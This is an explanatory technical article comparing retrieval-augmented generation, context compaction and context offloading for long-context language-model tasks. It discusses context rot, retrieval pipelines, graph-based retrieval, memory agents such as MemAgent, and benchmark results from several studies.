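# Retrieval, Compaction and Offloading for Long-Context Language-Model Tasks

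## Why a model may need help with a long text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It can take in only a limited amount of text in one call, and it tends to make more mistakes as the text gets longer. But people want to ask models about a whole corpus, or collection of documents, such as contracts, case files, company accounts or the source code of an operating system. There are three competing approaches to handling a corpus.

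Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the corpus for passages, or chunks, that match the question, and the model answers from those alone. Context compaction replaces the long text with a much shorter one, usually a summary. For example, a memory agent reads the text chunk by chunk and rewrites a short memory after each. Context offloading keeps the text outside the model, in files or program variables. The model inspects parts of it with code and with sub-calls, which are separate model calls that each handle one piece of the work. The recursive language model (RLM) is a popular system of this type. The baseline for all three methods is full-window reading, which gives the model the entire text at once.

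### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or parts of words. A token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one call. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning a model writes before it answers also counts toward this limit.

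GPT-2, released in 2019, had a context window of 1,024 tokens (Sandlund, 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management*). Extending the window took a lot of computation because the standard Transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Newer designs include some layers that need less computation, and the windows of leading models are now about a thousand times as large as GPT-2's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million, also with up to 128,000 of output. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, lists 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

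A million tokens is enough for ten copies of the first Harry Potter book, but many corpora are larger. Sandlund puts the full US tax code at roughly 3 million tokens and the source code of the Linux kernel at about 300 million. A collection of 300 annual reports would also total 3 million tokens if each were 10,000 tokens long, and real reports are often much longer. GPT-6 Astra could fit about 92 of these 10,000-token reports in one call, so an analyst would have to split the corpus across at least four calls.

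Larger windows would remove that obstacle. Some developers already advertise windows of 10 million tokens, and one has advertised 100 million. But models often read text badly even when it fits.

### Context rot

Context rot is the decline in the quality of a model's answers as its input gets longer, even when the input fits well within the context window. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks. Chroma makes a retrieval database, so it has an interest in this result, and the models it tested are now old. But later work on other models supports the same conclusion.

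*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents, with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one did worse at the greater length, and the exception scored below 30% at both. DeepSeek V3.1, the best model at 128,000 tokens, fell from 95.49% to 90.45%, so its errors roughly doubled. The models also invented answers more often when asked about things that the documents never mention. For DeepSeek V3.1, this rate rose from 6.35% to 7.71%.

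*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that performance tended to fall when irrelevant material was added to the input, even though the evidence and the difficulty of the task stayed the same. Longer texts may also be harder because they contain more passages that resemble the right one, but this result suggests that some of the loss comes from the mere presence of other text. That is probably the simplest argument for retrieval, compaction and offloading, since each gives the model less to read at a time.

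The same paper cites earlier work in which models kept finding single facts reliably but did much worse when they had to link several, so performance depends on the task as well as the length of the text.

### The same length, two different results

Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, as a baseline for a small model trained to divide up long texts. GPT-5.4 received whole documents of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. Its context window holds 1 million tokens, so even the longest document filled only about a third of it.

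Eight of RULER's thirteen tasks are needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model has to find a phrase or number planted in a long stretch of unrelated text. In the other five, the model follows a variable through a chain of assignments (one task), picks out frequent words (two) or answers ordinary questions (two).

Each document in OOLONG-synth is a long sequence of short items from a classification dataset. The model must infer each item's label and then answer a question about the labels as a whole, so no single passage contains the answer. The three types of question concern counts, users and dates. Skipping or mislabeling an item can make the total wrong.

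| Document length in tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on RULER | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth | 0.718 | 0.666 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| Random guessing on OOLONG-synth | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.184 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.161 |

Making the document 32 times as long did not change the score on RULER, but it lowered the score on OOLONG-synth by a third. The samples are small, with 65 problems per length on RULER and 30 on OOLONG-synth, so the slight rise between 80,000 and 160,000 tokens is not meaningful, and the overall fall has a wide margin of error. Random guessing also scores lower on the longer documents, which may account for a small part of the decline. Still, the scores fall at four of the five steps, and the gap between the two tests is very large. Sandlund attributes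 the decline to one model having too many items to keep track of in one window. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

### How the work grows with the text

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) offer a more general account in *Recursive Language Models*. They argue that how much text a model can handle depends on what it has to do with the text, and in particular on how the amount of work grows as the text gets longer. The analyst's 300 reports illustrate the different ways the work can grow.

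Suppose the analyst first asks for the revenue of one named company. The answer is one figure in one report, however many other reports there are. The analyst then asks which firm audits that company's largest customer. The company's report names the customer, and the customer's report names the auditor. This is a multi-hop question, which needs only a few facts, but the reader needs one fact to know which to look for next. The amount of work again stays the same as reports are added, though a reader who gets the first step wrong will look in the wrong place at the second.

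The analyst then asks how many of the companies took in more cash from financing than from operations. The reader must find two figures in every report, compare them, and keep a tally. Questions like this, which require counting, ranking or comparing facts from most of a corpus, are called aggregation questions, and the work they take grows linearly with the number of reports. Finally, the analyst asks for every pair of companies that share both an auditor and a region. With 300 companies there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs to consider, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of companies.

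| Work | The analyst's question | Steps with 300 reports | Steps with 600 reports | Benchmark of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one fact | One company's revenue | 1 fact | 1 fact | S-NIAH (one needle, from RULER) |
| Constant, linked facts | The auditor of its largest customer | 2 facts | 2 facts | BrowseComp-Plus |
| Linear | How many took in more cash from financing than from operations | 300 comparisons | 600 comparisons | OOLONG |
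| Quadratic | Which pairs share an auditor and a region | 44,850 pairs | 179,700 pairs | OOLONG-Pairs |

The questions also differ in evidence dispersion, or how widely the needed facts are spread across the corpus. The first question needs facts from one report, the second from two, and the last two from all 300.

In the quadratic case, the reading is only linear, because the analyst needs one auditor and one region from each report, 600 facts in all. The number of comparisons is what grows quadratically. If the names are consistent, an ordinary program can make those comparisons in an instant, but a model that tries to do the whole task in one pass, using only its window, can't hand them to a program. The answer can also be long. If the companies fell into thirty equal groups, the correct list would contain 1,350 pairs.

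Zhang and colleagues measured full-window reading on tests of each kind with GPT-5, whose window held 272,000 tokens. GPT-5 coped well with the single needle as the text grew. It scored 44.0 out of 100 on a version of OOLONG with 50 tasks and 131,000 tokens of text. For OOLONG-Pairs, they wrote 20 new, harder questions over the same kind of data, each asking for a list of matching pairs, and cut the text to 32,000 tokens. They marked the lists by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong entries. Although the text was only about a quarter as long, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, also scored 0.1, after scoring 36.0 on OOLONG.

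GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of linking facts, when it had to read everything directly. The 1,000 documents supplied with each question ran to between 6 and 11 million tokens and could not fit in the model's context window, so the score reflects the size of the window and not how well GPT-5 links facts that it can see.

### Newer models

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are several releases behind the current frontier. In June 2026 Anthropic published full-window scores for stronger models on GraphWalks, a benchmark that fills the window with a network of nodes named by random-looking strings. In one task, the model must list a given node's parents, which are the nodes that link to it. In the other, it must follow links outwards from a node to find every node exactly a given number of steps away. The second task is almost purely multi-hop reasoning, since the result of each step determines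 what to look for next.

When the text grew from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, the score of Claude Mythos 5, a limited-access model, fell from 99.96 to 97.5 on the parents task and from 91.1 to 79.4 on the outward search. The older Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 85.9 to 68.1 on the same search, and GPT-5.5 from 73.7 to 45.4. GPT-5.5 lost even more on the parents task, which is supposed to be easier, falling from 90.1 to 58.5. Anthropic took the GPT-5.5 figures from OpenAI and scored its own models under slightly amended rules, so it is safer to compare each model with itself at the two lengths than to compare the companies. Ordinary customers could not run the million-token problems, which are too long for Anthropic's public service.

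Context rot has shrunk, at least on GraphWalks, where Mythos 5 did better on the outward search at 1 million tokens than GPT-5.5 did at 256,000. The best models of late 2026 may therefore have less trouble with OOLONG-synth than GPT-5.4 did. But GraphWalks involves matching exact strings, while the analyst's third question requires a model to judge what each of several thousand items means and then count them. The GraphWalks result doesn't show how well Mythos 5 would do on that question.

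### A supplied corpus and an agent's own history

Sandlund describes compaction as a function that maps the current text *x* to a far shorter text *y*, with some loss. The definition doesn't specify where *x* comes from. In the analyst's case it is a supplied corpus, while in most commercial products it is the record of an agent's own work.

An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command or search, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and loop. Over a long job, old commands, search results and reasoning fill the context window, and the harness has to clear space. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI do this by summarising the history, a method called compaction. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the open web, with compaction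 starting at 200,000 tokens. This let the model use up to 10 million tokens on a question, and it scored 88.0%.

Long histories can also make models stop too early. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) examines four flagship models on three search benchmarks and finds that they gave up, or offered uncertain and wrong answers, long before the window was full. This happened even on easy and moderately difficult questions that the models could have solved. The paper also analyses seven ways of managing the history and concludes that they work by making the model search further after an unsuccessful attempt. This mainly helps with stopping too early, and a model that keeps searching can still miscount 300 cash-flow statements.

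A good score on a "long-context" test does not necessarily mean that a model can read a corpus well. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the long-context section consists of a single coding benchmark, ProgramBench, in which the agent rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% in runs that used up to the full million tokens, but the agent's own work fills much of the window in such a task.

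The two kinds of compaction also differ in how much detail they can safely drop. Zhang and colleagues point out that compaction presumes some early details can be discarded to make room for new ones. An agent's history contains many details like this, such as failed commands and searches that turned up nothing. But when the analyst is counting companies, dropping the cash figures from any one report can change the answer.

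## The case for retrieving relevant passages

Retrieval avoids that kind of loss because it never rewrites the corpus. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained a search model together with a language model of 400 million parameters, which took the best-matching chunks as input before answering. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their best version gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model that answered without retrieval.

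### From a question to fifteen passages

The analyst first asks for the revenue of one company, which we'll call Northwick. The settings below come from RAW-RAG, a deliberately simple pipeline. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it to compare with much more elaborate systems.

A program first cuts each report into 256-token chunks. Each chunk repeats the last 32 tokens of the one before, so a short sentence that crosses a boundary still appears whole in one of the chunks. A report of 10,000 tokens gives 45 chunks, and the 300 reports give 13,500.

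The program then indexes the chunks by keyword, by meaning or both. BM25, the standard keyword method, gives a chunk a higher score the more often it contains the question's words, though each repeat adds less and the score is adjusted for the chunk's length. Rare words count for more, because a word's weight is roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. If "revenue" occurs in 3,000 of the 13,500 chunks and "Northwick" occurs in 40, their weights are about 1.5 and 5.8, so the company's name affects the score much more than "revenue" does.

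BM25 will miss a passage that uses the word "turnover" when the question uses "revenue". An embedding model deals with this problem by converting each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model converts the question, and the program ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and each chunk's vector d, q·d / (|q||d|). But two companies' revenue paragraphs mean nearly the same thing, so their vectors may be hard to tell apart.

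Many systems run both a keyword search and an embedding search, then merge the two rankings. In reciprocal rank fusion, a chunk's score is typically the sum of 1/(60 + rank) across the lists it appears in. A chunk that comes third by keyword and tenth by embedding scores 1/63 + 1/70, or about 0.030. It ranks above a chunk that comes first in one list and is missing from the other, which scores 1/61, or about 0.016.

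RAW-RAG first uses embeddings alone to select the 128 chunks closest to the question. A second model, the reranker, then reads the question together with each chunk and scores the chunk's relevance. This is more accurate than comparing two vectors computed separately, but the reranker has to run once for every question-chunk pair, which would be slow for all 13,500 chunks. The top 15 chunks go to the model that writes the answer. They total 3,840 tokens, about an eighth of 1% of the corpus, and if one of them gives Northwick's revenue, the model can easily answer the question.

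The exact retrieval settings matter little within a broad range. Bao and colleagues varied them on MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions about long inputs, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. Passing the model 5 to 60 chunks gave a score within 1.3 points out of 100 of the default at every value they tried, and chunk sizes from 128 to 1,024 tokens made no significant difference. Removing the reranker lowered the score by 3.9 points, and passing only one chunk lowered it by 11.7. Passing 120 chunks lowered it by 14.6 points, which is the kind of drop expected from context rot.

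### What its supporters argue

Supporters of retrieval think most questions people ask resemble the one about Northwick's revenue, where a few passages contain everything needed and the rest of the corpus can only distract. Benchmarks can't really settle how common such questions are, because their designers choose the mix.

The next claim is easier to test: models answer more accurately from a short input than from a long one. LoCoMo is a benchmark of 1,540 questions about ten very long conversations. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.3% when given the whole conversation and 85.8% when given only the passages RAW-RAG retrieved, with similar instructions to answer briefly. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 80.6% to 90.9%. Both are small, older models, and the result is different with a newer one, as shown below.

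Supporters also value retrieval because it keeps the original wording, so an answer can cite the passage it came from and a person can check it. Lewis and colleagues noted that when the facts change, an engineer can replace the index without retraining the model. The same index also serves every later question about the corpus, whereas full-window reading has to supply the whole text each time.

### Searching again with what the first search found

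The analyst's next question, which firm audits Northwick's largest customer, is harder to answer with one search. The question doesn't contain the customer's name, and all 300 reports have a passage that names an auditor. The search will probably favour the passage about Northwick's own auditor, which could lead the model to give a plausible but wrong answer.

An agent can search in steps. It first searches for Northwick's largest customer and finds that Brackley Stores accounts for 31% of sales. It then searches for "Brackley Stores" and "auditor". This second query finds the right report because it contains a rare name, which the agent could not have known at the start. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, call this agentic search.

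How the agent words its query affects what it retrieves. The keyword tool in *A-RAG* (2026) comes with instructions to use names and terms of one to three words, and to avoid descriptions such as "the person who invented the telephone". By this standard, "Brackley Stores" is a better query than "Northwick's largest customer".

Simple keyword search can work very well with capable agents. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents either grep, which finds exact strings and patterns, or embedding search with reranking. They tested the agents on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. When results went straight into the model's context window, grep scored higher than embedding search for all ten combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 93.1% with grep and 75.9% with embeddings. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored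 76.7% and 75.0%, a difference of about two questions.

The harness mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep reached 93.1% in Chronos, the researchers' own harness, 16 points more than in Claude Code. But Chronos opened every run with the 15 best embedding results, so its grep agent also had some help from embedding search. In Codex, GPT-5.4's grep score fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the harness wrote the search results to a file that the model had to open separately.

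An agent can also repeat nearly the same search without making progress. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, print the log of an agent asked why prostate cancer cases rise in the farming areas of California. The agent made 13 searches that differed only slightly in wording, overflowed its context window five times, and returned an incomplete answer.

### Summary trees and entity graphs

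Some systems try to find the links between passages before anyone asks a question. RAPTOR groups similar chunks, has a model summarise each group, and then repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree. A search can return an original chunk for a narrow question or a higher-level summary for a broad one.

GraphRAG systems have a model extract entities, such as companies and people, and the relations between them to form a graph. In the analyst's corpus, an edge labelled "largest customer" would run from Northwick to Brackley Stores, and another edge would run from Brackley Stores to its auditor. The system could follow both edges in a single retrieval step. Microsoft's original GraphRAG also summarises clusters of related entities. HippoRAG2 starts at the entities in the question and uses a variant of PageRank to spread a score along the edges, so passages two or three edges away can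 rank highly.

The extraction step can lose information, though. *A2RAG* (2026) points out that graphs often omit numbers, dates and exceptions that are still in the text. A graph could link Northwick to its customer but leave out its revenue.

In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared basic retrieval with several of these systems on old novels and medical guidelines, using GPT-4o-mini. On questions about single facts in the novels, basic retrieval with reranking scored 60.9% and HippoRAG2 scored 60.1%. On questions that required linking facts in the novels, HippoRAG2 led by 53.4% to 42.9%. Its lead on linked facts in the medical guidelines was smaller, 62.0% to 58.6%, and Microsoft's GraphRAG scored only 47.0% there. RAPTOR did worse than basic retrieval on linked facts in both collections. So a graph can help with the analyst's auditor question, but the benefit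 depends heavily on which graph system is used.

These systems searched only once per question. An agent that searches repeatedly can find many of the same links itself. Fan and colleagues found that repeated search narrowed the gap between basic and graph retrieval. Graph retrieval kept an advantage on complex multi-hop questions, and the agents' searches were more stable when they used graphs.

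Chen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing nine set-ups on one biomedical collection. The collection has text descriptions of about 129,000 entities, such as genes, drugs and diseases, and an existing graph of 8.1 million relations between them. The only language model used was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores measure how often a correct entity came first in the model's answer, or among its first five.

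| Set-up | Correct entity first | Correct entity in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval, descriptions only | 61.5% | 75.2% |
| Basic retrieval, descriptions with direct relations added | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Existing graph only | 13.8% | 18.3% |
| Descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 56.0% | 69.7% |
| Descriptions and the existing graph | 64.2% | 78.0% |
| Fixed pipeline with query rewriting and reranking | 62.4% | 80.7% |
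| Agent with search, rewriting and reranking tools | 65.1% | 81.7% |
| Agent with document search only | 68.8% | 84.4% |
| Agent with document search and the existing graph | 60.6% | 78.9% |

The existing graph improved slightly on basic retrieval when the system also had the descriptions. The extracted graph made results worse, probably because it was less accurate and less complete. Adding each entity's direct relations to its description and running an ordinary search was much simpler and worked better than using either graph. For the analyst, this would mean attaching a short list of customers, auditors and subsidiaries to each report.

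The scores in the table are all multiples of 1/109, so the test set seems to have had 109 questions. If so, the best two set-ups in the first column differ by one question, and the existing graph beats basic retrieval by three. The results are better evidence that graphs are often unnecessary than that any one set-up is best.

Chen and colleagues also found that retrieving more relevant material did not reliably improve the answers. In one variant, the agent sent several queries at once and skipped documents it had already seen. The share of correct entities that the search found rose from 83.8% to 94.4%, but the share of questions with a correct entity listed first fell from 68.8% to 54.1%. In a separate analysis of a graph system, the entities that the model overlooked tended to come much later in the retrieved text than those it used. A wider search can therefore make the answers worse,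 because it gives the model more to read.

### Plain retrieval against elaborate memory systems

Agents and chat assistants often use more complicated systems to remember long conversations, which extract facts, write summaries, build graphs, and update or delete old entries. Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG with 12 of these systems, though not with all 12 on every benchmark. RAW-RAG came first in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model.

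| Benchmark and model | RAW-RAG | Best memory system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.7 | 93.1 |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 39.3 | 37.1 |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 43.8 |
| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.4 | 47.9 |

Some of these wins are tiny, and the lead on LongMemEval is less than one of its 500 questions. But the pipeline uses no summaries, graph or updating, so even a tie with the others would support the case for retrieval.

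Retrieving passages seems to work well in large part because it keeps the original text. On MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini, indexing extracted facts instead of the raw text lowered RAW-RAG's score by 19.6 points, while adding summaries or a graph lowered it by 5.8 points each. RAW-RAG also found sufficient evidence for 45.3% of the questions, compared with 19.1% to 40.0% for the six memory systems checked. When they had found sufficient evidence, all seven systems answered correctly between 80% and 90% of the time, so they differed mainly in how often they found it.

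The averages hide clear weaknesses. On the LongMemEval questions that combine facts from several sessions, RAW-RAG scored 76.3% and a system called EMem 82.1%, leaving out questions with no answer. The gaps are wider on MEME, which tests changing facts in long conversations. Its "cascade" questions involve a change to one fact that alters others, and its "invalidation" questions involve a fact that no longer holds, so that the model should decline to answer. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newer of the two models:

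| MEME task | RAW-RAG | Best memory system | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Tracking a changing fact | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Aggregation | 21 | 36 | 59 |
| Deletion | 29 | 48 | 63 |
| Cascade | 3.7 | 9.2 | 48.2 |
| Invalidation | 18.5 | 20.0 | 23.9 |

RAW-RAG performs about as well as full-window reading on recall and tracking, but far worse on aggregation, deletion and cascades. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could often count correctly when given the full text, so much of the loss on aggregation must come from passages the search left out. Retrieval would have the same problem with the analyst's cash-flow question, because 15 chunks cannot hold two figures from each of 300 reports.

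Reading the whole conversation scored 63.2% on average over the six tasks, compared with 43.2% for RAW-RAG. With GPT-4o-mini, RAW-RAG did better, scoring 39.3% to 29.3%. Whether models read short inputs better therefore depends partly on the model. When the text fits in the window and a strong model is available, retrieval may hurt more by leaving out useful text than it helps by shortening the input.

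### Finding the evidence and using it

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, either the search missed something or the model misused what it was given. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to tell these failures apart. It has 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. A program worked out the events and the logical links between them before a language model turned them into prose, so the researchers know which entries each question requires. Many of the questions are hard, such as which conclusions still hold after a piece of evidence turns out to be contaminated.

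They tested four retrieval variants, each with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,414 questions. Each case file had about 800 entries, and every variant passed 50 of them to the model. On average, the two models answered 10.5% of the questions correctly with embedding search alone, 14.5% with reranking, 11.8% with BM25 added as well, and 11.5% with extra rewordings of the question. The differences between the variants' overall scores, which also give partial credit, were within sampling error. The reranker in the second variant had little chance to help because it only reordered the 50 entries it received.

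The search found all the required entries for 782 questions, and the models got 20.6% of these right, compared with 1.3% of the other 632. Finding the evidence was clearly necessary, but the models still got about four out of five questions wrong when the search had found all of it.

Moharir and colleagues then gave the models only the required entries for those 782 questions, and accuracy rose from 20.6% to 36.1%. The surplus entries in the retrieved text had lowered accuracy, even though that text was only about an eighth as long as the full file. Presenting the same facts as structured data instead of prose raised accuracy again, to 56.8%. Most of the remaining errors were reasoning failures, which better search cannot fix.

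The same two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 17.8% when they read the whole file, more than with any of the four retrieval variants. RECON reports that retrieval led on the simplest task, looking up facts about times and events, but its whole-file average for that task includes six other models, several of them much weaker. The two models alone averaged 0.459 on that task with the whole file and 0.443 with the best retrieval variant.

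The results also suggest that leaving out irrelevant passages would help these models at least as much as finding every relevant one. If the search had found every required entry, accuracy would have risen from about 12% to about 21%, assuming the questions where it missed an entry were no harder than the others. When the models received only the required entries for every question, accuracy reached 38.4%.

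## The case for condensing the text into a running memory

A retrieval system selects passages before the answering model has read them, so it depends on someone searching for the right thing. Suppose the analyst asks which of the 300 companies is closest to running out of cash. In one report, a lender has waived a loan condition; in another, the company has sold its head office; in a third, suppliers now want payment in advance. An agent could search for each of these signs, but it would have to come up with them first. Supporters of compaction argue that only a method that reads everything can answer questions like this reliably.

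Full-window reading also covers everything but takes far more computation. To read all 3 million tokens of the reports at once, a standard Transformer would compare about 4.5 trillion pairs of tokens in each attention layer. Reading the same text in 600 windows of about 8,000 tokens takes about 20 billion comparisons per layer. If the model carries a memory of fixed size from one window to the next, each step takes about the same amount of computation, so doubling the length of the corpus roughly doubles the total.

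### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) summarised whole novels using versions of GPT-3 with a context window of only 2,048 tokens. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time at the first level, and so on until one summary covered the book. Each prompt also included earlier summaries from the same level, because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone.

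The summaries covered important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. About 5% of them matched the quality of human-written summaries. Readers could also use the tree of summaries to check the result, often tracing a claim in the final summary back to the original passage.

Sandlund calls this design a tree reduce and contrasts it with a sequential fold, in which the model reads from beginning to end and updates one record as it goes. A tree reduce is faster because its branches can run at the same time. A fold is better suited to tasks where the order of events matters, such as tracking a value that keeps changing.

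*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ReadAgent, a system that condenses a text but keeps the original available for rereading. A model divides the text into pages at natural breaks and shortens each page to a gist labelled with its page number. When asked a question, the model reads all the gists, chooses a few pages to reread in full, and answers using both the gists and those pages.

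In tests, ReadAgent used PaLM 2-L, which had a window of 8,000 tokens, to answer NarrativeQA's questions about books and film scripts. The books averaged 71,000 words. An automatic grader rated ReadAgent's answers about 13% higher than those of the best retrieval baseline, which searched the same pages. This supports the argument that an overview of the whole text helps a model decide what to look at, although the models and retrieval methods are now old.

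ReadAgent writes its gists without access to the question, so the same gists can serve many questions. On QuALITY, which has 2,086 questions about 230 articles, letting the model reread up to two pages per question cut the number of words it processed by 20.4% compared with reading the full article each time. But the gists get longer as the text does. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gists will eventually no longer fit in the context window, and that conventional retrieval can handle larger collections.

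### Compaction in coding tools

Sandlund divides the compaction that coding agents use on their own histories into masking, summarisation and trained compaction.

Masking removes text according to a fixed rule. The system in Anthropic's *Context editing* can clear old tool results, such as file contents and search results, once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It replaces each cleared result with a placeholder and by default keeps the three most recent results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as one of the safest and lightest forms of compaction. An agent can usually reopen a file if it needs the contents again.

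Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. In one of Anthropic's examples, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 to 3,000. In the default prompt, Anthropic asks for the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps, and anything else worth preserving, such as the user's preferences.

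According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a developer can have Claude summarize a conversation on request or once it reaches a set length, and can keep recent turns word for word. OpenAI also offers compaction on request or at a threshold, but it returns an encrypted item that people can't read, so a developer can't directly check what the item keeps.

Summaries don't always justify the extra work. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared them with masking on software-engineering tasks. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, agents solved 54.8% of the tasks with masking and 53.8% with summaries. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, masking led by five points with reasoning on, and summaries led by 0.4 points with it off. Recent history seems to contain most of what a coding agent needs.

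A model can be trained to summarise its own history. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes how the coding company Cursor did this with its model, Composer. Whenever the history reaches a set length, Composer summarises it and continues from the summary. The reward for the finished task applies to every token Composer wrote, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that helped it succeed.

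Cursor found on its own private benchmark that Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for those from a carefully written summarisation prompt, and halved the loss of accuracy that compaction caused. *CompactionRL* (2026) also improved results on two public coding benchmarks by training summaries and actions under the same reward, but its training made summaries more detailed, so shorter summaries are evidently not always better. Its gains also didn't consistently carry over when the agent worked in a single window without compaction.

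OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows in this way. OpenAI saw it work for more than 24 hours on some tasks. But all of these agents were summarising their own work, much of which is disposable.

### How MemAgent reads a corpus

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies trained compaction to a supplied text. It starts with the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, and gives each a window of about 8,000 tokens. The window has 1,024 tokens for the question, 5,000 for the current chunk of text, 1,024 for the memory and 1,024 for the model's output, and the prompt's formatting takes up the rest.

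The model starts with an empty memory. It reads the question and the first chunk, and writes a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. For each later chunk, it reads the question, the current memory and the chunk, and writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the final memory alone. The memory is ordinary text, so the method needs no change to the model's architecture, and a person can read every version.

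In one logged run, the question was where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* was based. The first chunk didn't mention the film, but it described a songwriting team based in New York City, and the model recorded this as possibly useful. The second chunk contained nothing relevant. The third contained an article naming Adriana Trigiani as the film's director and another placing her in Greenwich Village. The model added both facts and the answer to its memory, which still included the songwriting team and didn't change through the remaining chunks.

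Yu and colleagues also describe the method in terms of probability. An ordinary language model calculates the probability of a text x by predicting each token from all the earlier ones:

p(x) = ∏ₙ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The earlier text therefore has to stay in the window. MemAgent puts a memory in its place. If cₖ is the k-th chunk and mₖ is the memory after it, the probability becomes

p(x) = Σ ∏ₖ p(cₖ | mₖ₋₁) · p(mₖ | cₖ, mₖ₋₁)

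The factor p(cₖ | mₖ₋₁) is the read step, which predicts the chunk from the previous memory. The factor p(mₖ | cₖ, mₖ₋₁) is the write step, which produces a new memory from the chunk and the previous memory. The sum covers every possible sequence of memories, but in practice the model writes only one memory at each step and never computes the sum.

This formula leaves out the question. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (Li, Yeh and Li, 2026) writes the update more simply as mₖ = f(mₖ₋₁, cₖ, q), where q is the question. Because the question guides every update, the model can ignore most of the text. But the model would have to reread all 300 reports to answer the analyst's next question, whereas ReadAgent could reuse its gists.

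Each update also has to wait for the one before it. *MemDuet* (2026) reduces the waiting by having the model scan many chunks in parallel and mark those that might require a memory update. The model then checks the marked chunks against the current memory, updates the memory from the first chunk that passes, and re-evaluates the later ones.

### Training the memory

A model can follow this procedure without special training, but Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the memories it writes. They didn't need examples of good memories, because a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't.

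The model attempts each question 16 times. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failures less likely. Every memory update in an attempt gets the same advantage as the answer. The method, which extends an algorithm called DAPO, also limits how far the model can change in one step.

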